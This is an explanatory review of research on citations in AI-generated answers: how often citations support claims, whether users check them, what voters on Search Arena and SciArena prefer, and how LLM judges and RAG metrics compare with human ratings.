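Citations may make people feel that they don't need to check an answer. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but felt no need to open the citations. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used, which would not reveal a mistake in those sources.

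These rates limit how much citation support can affect a vote. Suppose two answers have the same wording and number of citations, but only one is supported by its citations. If readers check the citations in 10 percent of comparisons and then choose the supported answer 90 percent of the time, it wins 54 percent of the votes. If they check in 1 percent of comparisons, it wins 50.4 percent, and a researcher would need more than 100,000 votes to detect the difference reliably.

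### When sources help people spot mistakes

Sources can still help people avoid wrong answers. In a controlled experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, while sources made them rely less on the incorrect ones. This is better than a general rise in trust, because people were telling good answers from bad ones.

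A citation may be more useful when it shows the evidence directly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about a dataset, in two experiments with 90 people each. When users hover over a claim, they see the analysis steps and results, so they don't have to open and search another page. When the chatbot made no mistakes, people tended to rate correct claims with citations as more accurate than those with no explanation. When it sometimes made mistakes, people appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate if they had citations.

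In that system, a citation leads to a calculation that either produces the claimed number or doesn't. A web page is harder to use as evidence because the reader has to find the right passage and decide whether it supports the claim. RAG systems could make this easier by showing the relevant sentence beside each claim. Łajewska and Balog's grounding explanations came close to this by linking passages to individual statements, but the answer shown opposite had a note that it lacked support. Their experiment can't show whether readers would have noticed the difference from the passages alone.

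## Two 2023 studies in which people liked less supported answers

Readers who seldom open sources may well like an answer that its citations don't support. Two 2023 studies reported that people preferred the less supported answers. Both tested systems from early 2023 or before, so their figures are out of date. The evidence in each study is also weaker than its main result suggests.

### An audit of four AI search engines

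*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 questions in February and March 2023. These products searched the web and wrote answers with numbered citations. The questions ranged from simple factual ones that people had typed into Google to Oxford entrance essay questions such as "Should wealth be inheritable?"

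Crowd workers first saw each answer with its citations removed and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that it was helpful and informative. They then opened the cited pages and judged whether each one supported its sentence fully, partly or not at all. When three workers judged the same 250 answers, any two of them agreed at least 82 percent of the time.

The researchers turned the judgements into two scores:

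- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. It leaves out sentences that make no claim about the world, such as a question to the user.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation with partial support counts only if the sentence's citations support all of it together and none of them does so alone.

Suppose a system explains why leaves change colour in three sentences with five citations (all invented):

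| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves look green because they contain chlorophyll. | Page A has all of this. Page B is about garden tools. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| In autumn, trees break down the chlorophyll, which reveals yellow pigments. | Page C covers the breakdown, and page D covers the pigments. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Cool nights and sunny days make the reds brighter. | Page E mentions only the cool nights. | No | 0 of 1 |

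Citation recall is 2/3, or 67 percent, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60 percent. Dropping the citations to pages B and E would raise precision to 100 percent and leave recall at 67 percent, so a system can score well on precision by citing less.

These are the results for the four products:

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
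| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported their sentence. YouChat, which rarely gave citations that fully supported a sentence, greatly lowers the first average, which is 65.0 percent for the other three systems.

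### Four points behind a correlation of −0.96

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness. They conclude that "the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations". But the four pairs of averages in the table above give exactly this figure, so the correlation is across four systems rather than thousands of answers.

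The correlation is based on only four data points. If precision and usefulness were unrelated, a correlation this strong would still occur by chance 4 to 5 percent of the time. The systems also differ little in usefulness, with only 0.28 points between the best and worst.

Even a reliable correlation between systems wouldn't show which individual answers people find useful. Suppose one system gives three answers with citation precision of 80, 90 and 100 percent, and people rate them 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. Another system gives three answers with precision of 50, 60 and 70 percent, rated 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Within each system, people prefer the answers with better citations. But the system with worse citations has the higher average rating, perhaps because it writes more clearly.

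The paper's tables contain a similar reversal. Across the averages for 12 types of question, precision and usefulness correlate at +0.74. The correlation is also positive within each system, at 0.25 for Bing Chat, 0.37 for NeevaAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.68 for YouChat, although the two lowest figures could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't prove that people like well-supported answers, because some types of question are easier than others. Liu and colleagues suspect that citation recall depends on whether the search finds a relevant page. Recall averaged 44.3 percent for the Oxford essay questions, which few web pages answer directly, and 63.4 percent for Google questions with a short factual answer. Raters also found the answers to the factual questions more useful. Relevant pages may therefore have improved both the citations and the answers. The researchers published their ratings,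 so others could compare individual answers to the same type of question.

### Copying as a cost of grounding

The workers rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so a bad citation could not have changed their ratings. If the systems with better citations did write less useful answers, the reason must be in the text of the answers.

Liu and colleagues think the reason is copying. When a system copies or closely paraphrases a page, the page almost always supports the sentence, but the sentence may not answer the question. For example, one essay question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, and Bing Chat paraphrased two pages about biological evolution. Both citations were accurate, but the answer didn't address the question. Paraphrasing a page about societies could have produced a useful answer, so part of the problem was poor retrieval.

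The researchers measured copying by comparing sentences with the passages that supported them, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared sequences of words. Bing Chat scored 44.1, and the other three systems scored between 22.3 and 30.0. Across the four systems, BLEU correlated with citation precision at 0.80, but chance would produce a correlation that high about 20 percent of the time. Perplexity copied the least and still had the second-highest precision.

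*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested copying more directly by keeping the sources the same. GPT-4 answered each question by stringing together word-for-word quotations. It then rewrote that answer as a paraphrase, as a shorter version that could draw conclusions, and as a version that could add information. Crowd workers rated answers to 480 questions, again without seeing the citations.

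Copying the sources' wording seems to make answers less useful, since usefulness rose as the answers moved away from it. For example, one question was whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted answer contained four facts about the films and directors but no yes or no. The shorter version began with "No" and added that one director was Argentine and the other British.

Citation precision, however, stayed between 95 and 100 percent in all these versions. So a system can write in its own words and still cite accurately, at least if it selects its evidence before it writes. When GPT-4 answered without sources and a separate tool looked for citations afterwards, the citations fully supported only 43.4 percent of the sentences.

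The figure was 15.0 percent for Google's Gemini in August and September 2024, but workers found Gemini's answers about as useful as GPT-4's shorter versions, which had far better support. The weaker support apparently didn't lower ratings from people who saw only the text. People who checked the support took over 40 percent longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one.

### Answers that repeat the user's words

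Chiesurin and colleagues studied conversations in which people ask a series of questions about Wikipedia topics. They compared a small model trained on such conversations with a 2022 version of GPT-3 that had no special training. Both models received passages from the same search component. They also tested GPT-3 without passages and included answers written by people.

Two annotators judged whether 500 answers from each source were grounded and whether they were faithful. The study counted a grounded answer as faithful only if it also answered the question and fit the conversation. In a separate task, for each of 250 questions, five people chose between the small model's answer and one of the others. They could also choose both or neither.

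| Source of the answer | Grounded | Faithful | Share of the question's words repeated | Chose this answer | Chose the small model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with passages | 62.4% | 57.8% | 8.7% | | |
| GPT-3 with passages | 46.2% | 39.6% | 37.0% | 70% | 33% |
| GPT-3 without passages | 22.6% | 22.0% | 38.0% | 45% | 43% |
| People | 98.6% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 74% | 46% |

People clearly preferred GPT-3 with passages to the small model, even though GPT-3's answers were less often grounded or faithful. Groundedness and faithfulness are separate measures, and 6.6 percent of GPT-3's answers were grounded but not faithful.

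The annotators compared every answer with the passage that the dataset lists as the correct source, which the search component had not necessarily found. An answer that GPT-3 drew from a different retrieved passage could therefore have failed the test. The researchers also noticed that many unfaithful answers included extra details that may have been true.

In the comparison with passages, 48 percent of the GPT-3 answers people chose were unfaithful, even though people could read the correct passage. Chiesurin and colleagues take this to mean that people preferred unfaithful answers to faithful ones. But about 60 percent of all GPT-3's answers were unfaithful, so unfaithful answers were less common among the chosen answers than overall. If the 250 questions had the same mix of answers as the original 500, people chose GPT-3's faithful answers 93 percent of the time and its unfaithful ones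 56 percent of the time. As in the search engine audit, people favored systems whose answers were less supported, but within a system they favored the better supported answers.

The researchers suggest that people preferred GPT-3 partly because it repeated more of the user's own words. This can't be the whole explanation, because human-written answers repeated few of those words and were still preferred to the small model's. GPT-3's answers with passages were also longer, averaging 24 words against 9. People who preferred GPT-3 mostly mentioned its conversational style or the amount and variety of information. Only 27 of their 558 comments referred to the passage, compared with 76 of 359 from people who preferred the small model.

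A further experiment did isolate the effect of repetition. The researchers edited 15 pairs of answers so that the two answers in each pair differed only in how many of the question's words they repeated, and asked 20 people about each pair. People trusted the answer with more repetition 58 percent of the time and the other 32 percent. In similar tests, they trusted full sentences over fragments by 66 to 26 percent.

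All the answers in this experiment were faithful, and participants read in the instructions that the answers were correct. The results show that wording alone can raise trust, but not that repetition makes people trust an answer that the passage contradicts, which is the danger described in the paper.

### Citation support in 2025 and 2026

Later audits cover newer products but mostly rely on automatic checkers instead of people. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research tools. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote research reports.

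Two other audits examined AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's results. The AI company Oumi used short factual questions in an analysis for the New York Times, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions.

| Audit | Date | What the checker examined | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | Citations from nine tools | 31–79%, depending on the tool |
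| Oumi | Early 2026 | Claims in AI Overviews | 67% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Citations from the 11 leading commercial models | 39–77%, depending on the model |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health | 57% |

These figures show no clear improvement on the 74.5 percent that human raters found in 2023. They aren't directly comparable, though, because some of the newer systems write long reports on harder questions and the audits count support differently. Onweller and colleagues, for instance, applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent.

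The measured share of unsupported claims also depends on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's answer tool. One found 28.8 percent of them unsupported, and the other found 11.0 percent. The 57 percent figure for health answers was corrected upward from 47 percent because the checker was stricter than human coders. The corrected figure has a 95 percent interval of 45 to 69 percent.

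A page can also be relevant without supporting the sentence that cites it. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, 93.7 percent of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7 percent led to one that supported the claim. More searching lowered the share that supported the claim. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92 percent for both models throughout.

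An answer can be well grounded and still have poor citation support if its citations point to the wrong pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims had support from a different page cited in the same answer.

A poorly supported answer can still be correct. Oumi found that 91 percent of AI Overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported. Accuracy rose when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that lacked full support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. Google objected that the test questions were not typical of real searches and that some reference answers were wrong.

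For the health questions, Agnoli and colleagues scored each answer against criteria written by physicians. The correlation between these scores and citation support was 0.01, and answers with no citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that Gemini writes mostly from what it learned in training and finds citations afterwards. Testing this would require comparing its answers with and without retrieval, which the audit did not do.

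## Votes on web-search answers and scientific answers

Search Arena, a public voting site for AI systems that search the web, has compared answers written with and without retrieval. It is a separate tab on Chatbot Arena and collects votes in the same way, but voters can click the citations in an answer to open its sources.

In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues published 24,069 conversations from the site's first seven weeks, with 12,652 votes on 13 models. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and wrote in about 70 languages. Only 19.3 percent of their prompts asked for a specific fact, while the rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or practical instructions.

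The voters judged answers to their own questions. Only the person asking knows exactly what they wanted, but people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may miss mistakes. Three experts judged a sample of 100 pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Miroyan and colleagues therefore treat a vote as a record of which answer the user preferred, not which was correct.

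These votes are an early sample. By 29 January 2026, the site had collected 183,043 votes on 19 models, according to Arena (2026).

### A model with and without search

In one test, the researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Search Arena with its web search turned off, against opponents that could all search. Voters preferred the system with search 126 times and Gemini 90 times, with 99 ties. Leaving out ties, the systems with search won 58 percent of the votes, with a 95 percent interval of about 52 to 65 percent. The paper's p-value of 0.009 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.02.

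The result probably understates the value of search, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models on the site and many of its opponents were weaker. It won about 67 percent of its contests with search turned on, but only 42 percent of non-tied votes without it. The 25-point gap is a rough estimate, since the mix of opponents may have differed.

Voters favoured search most clearly on factual questions. They might have been responding to the citations instead of the retrieved information, since a model that doesn't search has no results to cite. A second test therefore hid the citations and compared Gemini with and without search on the ordinary Chatbot Arena. Voters chose the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, and declared 245 ties.

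Voters preferred the version with search on factual questions (p = 0.012), even though they couldn't see any citations, which suggests that retrieval improved the text. But the researchers looked at several types of question, so one p-value this low could be due to chance.

These tests show that retrieval can affect votes when a question needs it. But they compare answers written with and without search, so they can't show whether a more relevant page leads to a more popular answer.

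Miroyan and colleagues came a little closer to testing the effect of relevance by comparing versions of the same model that received different amounts of web text, although more text isn't necessarily more relevant. Perplexity's sonar-pro had an average win rate of 63.9 percent with a large amount and 57.6 percent with a medium amount. For GPT-4o, the difference was not significant. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Arena found that the two versions of sonar-pro were almost even against each other, at 52 to 48 percent.

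Accuracy on short factual questions did not explain the votes well either. Ten of the systems answered the same 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of questions with one correct answer. All scored between 89 and 93 percent, but their win rates on Search Arena ranged from 29 to 67 percent. GPT-4o mini with search had the lowest win rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search had the highest, although their SimpleQA scores were 91.2 and 90.6 percent, respectively.

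### Longer answers and more citations

To see which features of an answer went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues added them to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βz))

The new term is βz, where z is the difference between the two answers on some feature and β is the coefficient the researchers estimate. Because the formula still includes the systems' overall scores, β doesn't just reflect which system is generally better.

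The value of z is not the number of extra citations. The researchers followed a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that created Chatbot Arena. It divides the difference between the answers by their total:

z = normalised value of (A − B) / (A + B)

Six citations against four counts the same as 12 against eight, because the fraction is 0.2 in both cases. After normalising, one unit of z is most likely one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.3, an answer with 13 citations would be one unit ahead of an answer with seven.

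The table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer one unit ahead wins when the two systems have equal scores. For supporting citations, this chance is 1 / (1 + e^−0.285), or 0.571.

| What the answer has more of | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
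| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | |
| Citations to Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Length had the largest coefficient. It mattered less for factual questions, where answers averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for questions that called for analysis. LMSYS had found a similar preference for longer answers in ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, where the coefficient was 0.249 for length and 0.031 or less for lists, headers and bold text.

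Voters who prefer longer answers don't necessarily like padding, since a longer answer may contain more of what they wanted. LMSYS warns that its method can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other qualities correlated with it.

Answer length doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of citations, since both remained significant when Arena analyzed them together in the 7,000 early votes. But adding citations doesn't reliably win votes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning and still tended to win more often. In their written reasoning, they discard search results that don't help with the question.

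In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) independently analysed the published votes. Across the full dataset, longer answers and answers with more citations did better, as in the original paper. But in the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the voter picked a winner, only length had a significant effect. A sample of that size would usually detect a coefficient as large as 0.209, so the effect of citation count was probably smaller than that in these comparisons.

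Extra citations may matter less once both answers have some. That would fit the experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which participants did not trust answers with five citations significantly more than answers with one.

Yang also found no significant effect of the quality or political leaning of the news sources. There was little variation in quality to test, because 90 to 96 percent of the news citations, depending on the provider, went to high-quality outlets.

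Voters were less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia, possibly because they care whether a source suits the question. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest they lost because its articles are often long and broad, and may be out of date for questions about current events. In one example, a user who asked for sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. But the effect is small, and voters may have noticed the old information without looking at the source.

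### Citations that are irrelevant to the claim

The paper uses the two 57 percent figures in the table to warn that citations may sway voters even when they don't support the text. The researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight types of question and could collect the cited pages for 780 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the answers into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

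"Irrelevant" here describes how the page relates to one claim in the answer, whereas topical relevance describes how it relates to the user's question. Suppose a user asks for a good laptop under $1,500, and the answer says that a certain model's battery lasts 12 hours. The answer cites a detailed review of that laptop, but the review never mentions the battery. The review is a good search result for the user's question, but it doesn't support the claim about the battery.

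The labelling instructions had no category for a case like this. They reserved "irrelevant" for claims that had nothing at all to do with the page, but the model had to choose one of three labels. When the researchers inspected citations labelled "irrelevant", they found loosely related sources and claims that departed subtly from the page, so many of the pages were probably on the right topic. The coefficient of 0.273 is evidence about poor citation support, and it doesn't show that people like answers built on irrelevant documents.

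Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations", but their sample is too small to establish this. Even if all 780 conversations had a clear winner, the 95 percent interval around each coefficient would extend roughly 0.14 either way, which corresponds to a winning chance of about 53 to 60 percent. Supporting citations could matter about twice as much as irrelevant ones without the difference being detectable in this sample.

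The method also scales each type of citation separately, so one unit may stand for several supporting citations but only one or two irrelevant ones. Equal coefficients therefore don't mean that one irrelevant citation affects votes as much as one supporting citation. Longer answers also make more claims, which gives them room for more citations of both types, and the paper doesn't mention controlling for length in this part of the analysis.

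Labelling errors would make the two types look more alike than they are. For instance, if the program failed to collect the part of a page that supported a claim, the model could label a good citation "irrelevant". Human experts checked some of the labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the model.

The researchers describe all these results as correlations and call for controlled experiments. One such experiment would be to show voters the same answer with different citations.

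### Researchers voting on scientific answers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. Most of the votes come from 102 graduate or PhD students with at least two peer-reviewed publications each. They had an hour of training before voting. By January 2026, the site had 20,832 votes on 47 models.

For each question, the site searches a large collection of research papers and picks the 30 best passages. It gives the same 30 to two models, and each selects which to cite. Another model then puts the citations in a standard style and removes formatting such as bold text, so that presentation doesn't influence the vote.

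In SciArena, as in the maths tutoring study, the competing answers share their retrieved text, so its relevance can't explain why one beats the other. The votes can show which uses of the documents researchers prefer, but not whether they would prefer answers based on better documents. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so relevance varied, but Miroyan and colleagues didn't grade how relevant the pages were to the questions. They published the pages' addresses, so other researchers could grade the pages and compare the grades with the votes.

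SciArena's votes are fairly consistent. A second expert from a closely related field agreed with the original vote 82 percent of the time. When researchers judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94 percent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues used almost the same statistical method as Search Arena but found much weaker effects of length and citation count. The coefficient for length was 0.141, which gives a longer answer a 54 percent chance of winning. The coefficient for citation count was 0.039, which gives an answer with more citations a 51 percent chance.

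The bigger difference was in how voters responded to citations that didn't support the text. In a sample of 3,000 votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had a coefficient of −0.154. One more unit of supporting citations corresponded to a 54 percent chance of winning, and one more unit of irrelevant or contradicting citations to a 46 percent chance. The sample is almost four times as large as Search Arena's, and the gap between the two coefficients is too wide to be due to chance.

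One of the site's examples contains a bad citation. A researcher asked whether the pandemic led scientists to form new partnerships or expand existing ones. Llama 4 Scout answered that they tended to expand existing ones, and cited a paper. But the paper was about emergency managers dealing with hurricanes during the pandemic, and it found that they worked with both existing and new partners. A search program could easily rank the passage highly because it and the question are both about collaboration in a pandemic.

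On this site, answers with poor citation support tended to lose, but the negative coefficient doesn't prove that researchers based their votes on the citations. Unsupported statements are probably more often wrong or irrelevant, so an expert might have rejected an answer because of the claim itself, without checking the citation.

### New sources and repeated citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 of SciArena's votes, leaving out ties and answers without citations. It also uses 169 comparisons from *ResearchQA* (2025), a collection of about 21,400 questions drawn from survey articles in 75 fields. In both datasets, the people judging the answers had access to the cited sources.

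The researchers separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with a formula called Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. The examples below show how the two measures differ.

| Citations in the answer | Count | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One to each of four papers | 4 | 2 |
| Two to each of four papers | 8 | 2 |
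| One to each of eight papers | 8 | 3 |
| Seven to one paper and one to another | 8 | 0.54 |

The analysis also accounted for which models wrote the answers, how long each answer was, and how much of its content was missing from the other answer. Each result is the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on one measure grows by one standard deviation and the other measures stay the same.

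In SciArena, greater diversity raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a higher citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. Both effects are small, and the interval for diversity (0.1 to 3.5 points) nearly includes zero. In ResearchQA, diversity raised the chance by 11.7 points and citation count lowered it by 6.5 points, but these estimates are much less precise because they are based on only 169 comparisons.

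In SciArena, the average age of the papers an answer cited had no significant effect on votes. The researchers couldn't test this in ResearchQA because its citations had no dates.

ResearchQA showed a clear penalty for mismatched citations, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Readers can spot this mistake without opening a source, so it is easier to notice than a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

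The ResearchQA results have another weakness. Every comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis of these votes didn't separate the effect of the model from the effects of answer length and source diversity. If one model wrote longer answers, cited more varied sources and was also more accurate, the analysis could attribute votes that the model won for accuracy to length and diversity. This may partly explain the very large effect of length in this dataset, 21.4 points. The problem is less likely in SciArena, which compared many pairs of models.

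In SciArena, Hou and colleagues found no significant effect of length (−1.2 points), but Zhao and colleagues had found a positive one. One likely reason for the difference is that Hou and colleagues controlled for content that appeared in only one of the answers. Such content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points, so researchers may like longer answers for the extra information rather than the length itself.

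### Why the results on citation count differ

The table puts the estimates on a common scale. Each figure is the chance that an answer wins if it has one unit more citations than its opponent and the two would otherwise be equally likely to win.

| Analysis | Votes | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Miroyan and colleagues | Search Arena | 55% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SciArena | 51% |
| Hou and colleagues | SciArena | 46% |
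| Hou and colleagues | ResearchQA | 44% |

The units differ because Hou and colleagues used the difference in the number of citations without dividing it by the total. The two SciArena rows are still informative because the votes come from the same site and the same group of researchers. Differences in expertise, access to sources or type of question are therefore unlikely to explain why one estimate is slightly positive and the other negative. The most likely explanation is that the two analyses held different variables constant.

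Zhao and colleagues counted all extra citations, including those to new papers. Hou and colleagues held source diversity constant, so their estimate mostly describes extra citations to the same sources. For example, citing each of four papers twice instead of once raises the count without adding a source, and researchers may see the repeated citations as clutter.

Citing additional papers raises both measures. If both rise by one standard deviation, the combined effect is −1.7 points (1.8 − 3.5) in SciArena and +5.2 points (11.7 − 6.5) in ResearchQA. The finding that people prefer fewer citations therefore doesn't mean they prefer fewer sources.

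Differences in retrieval may explain part of the gap between Search Arena's 55 percent and SciArena's 51 percent, which came from similar methods. Search Arena's systems ran their own searches, and those that read more web text also cited more pages, so a long list of citations could be a sign that a system had found more information. In SciArena, both models had the same 30 passages, so a model that cited more hadn't retrieved more.

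Expertise is another plausible reason. Someone who knows a field can recognise the papers and tell when a well-known study doesn't say what an answer claims. A member of the public asking about an unfamiliar subject may have little to go on except whether the answer cites a source. Unsupported citations had opposite associations with votes on the two sites, which fits this explanation, but the sites also differed in their documents, formatting and citation labels.

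Search Arena's users could also click on the citations, which weakens access to sources as an explanation. The researchers may have opened citations more often, or understood more of what they found, but neither site's analysis shows whether voters checked a source.

The type of question doesn't explain the gap well either. In Search Arena, citation count mattered most for questions that called for analysis and had no significant effect when people wanted practical guidance. SciArena's questions are mostly about scientific concepts, recent progress and open problems, which seem closer to analysis. If question type were the main reason for the gap, citations should have mattered more in SciArena than in Search Arena, but they mattered less.

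A direct test would be to show researchers and the public the same answers, varying the number and quality of citations at random. If only the researchers marked down answers with unsupported citations, that would be good evidence that expertise affects how people judge citations.

### What four LLM judges preferred

Hou and colleagues also had four openly available language models judge the same pairs. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic is trained to judge answers. The models read the question and both answers, but unlike the human voters, they couldn't open the sources. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, in case it tended to choose whichever answer came first.

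These are the SciArena results, in percentage points for one standard deviation. An asterisk marks an effect that was not significant.

| Judge | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 | +18.0 |
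| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

All four models favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork heavily penalised answers with more citations, while the number of citations hardly affected Gemma's and Qwen's judgements. The three general-purpose models strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork, like the researchers, showed no clear preference. Replacing Gemma with Skywork could therefore change how systems rank, even if their answers stayed the same.

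Changing the instructions made little difference. When the researchers told the models not to let length influence them, at least 97 percent of their decisions stayed the same. Asking them to reason step by step left at least 84 percent unchanged.

In ResearchQA, none of the models significantly penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list, although these had lowered human judges' preference for an answer by 10.1 points. However, when the researchers deliberately put false publication years in an answer's reference list or scrambled the words in the titles, a model's preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points.

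False past years did more damage than future years, even though future years are obviously wrong. This makes it doubtful that the models were checking whether the references were valid.

The researchers also swapped the web addresses within a reference list, so that titles linked to the wrong papers. This lowered the models' preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four models. A person who clicked one of those links would have noticed the error immediately.

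## How automatic judges compare with users

Asking people to assess answers is slow and expensive. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) say in *Auto-Judge* that a large evaluation campaign such as TREC can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. A team that changes its prompt or search index every week can't recruit a new panel each time, so many teams use LLM judges instead. Farzi and colleagues say that people often prefer a weak, cheap signal to none.

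They also describe three ways a judge's scores can mislead. A judge may favour text from its own model. A judge and a RAG system may work so similarly that a high score shows only how alike they are. The judge's model may have been trained on the test material. To reduce that last risk, their benchmark runs judges on new answers before the human assessments become public.

An automatic judge can avoid all three problems and still measure the wrong thing. A team can ask it whether the passages are about the question, whether they support the answer, or which of two answers is better. The results can differ across these questions as much as they do with human raters.

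### What the judge is asked

In one test, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* used 20 answers to questions that the supplied material covered only in part. The author had checked each answer for unsupported claims and found none in five of them. The testing library Ragas has a faithfulness score, which measures how closely an answer keeps to the supplied passages. All 20 answers scored below full marks, so Ragas matched the author on 15, the same result as flagging every answer. A judge with instructions written for this task matched the author on 19.

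Ragas gave lower scores to answers that offered advice, did arithmetic with figures from the passage, or said "I don't have that information". The score worked as intended, since none of these statements appear in the passage. But a user may want all three, and a team that chose its prompt by this score could end up with a system that is less willing to admit when it lacks information.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared scores from Ragas and three other libraries with human ratings of a telecoms company's RAG system. Two employees rated the system's answers to 96 questions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and the right amount of detail. Their ratings correlated at 0.85. The libraries' faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings. Brabant had expected this because those scores compare an answer with the retrieved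 passages rather than the reference answer.

In the study, the ratings correlated at 0.35 with the share of the necessary words that the search had found, so that share accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in them. The ratings correlated at only 0.05 with whether the search had found the right document. Some documents ran to thousands of words, so the system could retrieve part of the right one and still miss the answer.

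One automatic retrieval score reached nearly 0.7, which Brabant considers too high to reflect retrieval alone. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so a program that ignored the answers and scored only how easy each question is would still correlate with human ratings. But it would give every RAG system the same score. A study of one system can't rule out that a judge's scores reflect question difficulty, so Brabant recommends testing judges on at least two systems that answer the same questions.

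*Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) compared how well different document labels predict users' satisfaction with conventional web search. A language model's usefulness ratings improved the predictions more than relevance ratings from either a model or people did. These users opened the documents themselves, so the result may not hold for people who read only a generated answer.

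### Agreement with annotators and with users

Automatic judges can closely match human ratings of satisfaction. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators independently rated 150 conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks for simulated users. Judges using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 correlated with the human ratings at 0.85 and 0.83. The human ceiling, based on how well the annotators agreed with one another, was also 0.85.

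But the annotators' satisfaction ratings did not predict whether the agent had completed the task. In a random pair of one successful and one failed conversation, the ratings scored the successful one higher 44 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A separate automatic check of whether the agent had resolved the task ranked such pairs correctly 73 percent of the time, on another set of conversations. An annotator may be satisfied with a polite conversation and not notice that the promised refund never went through.

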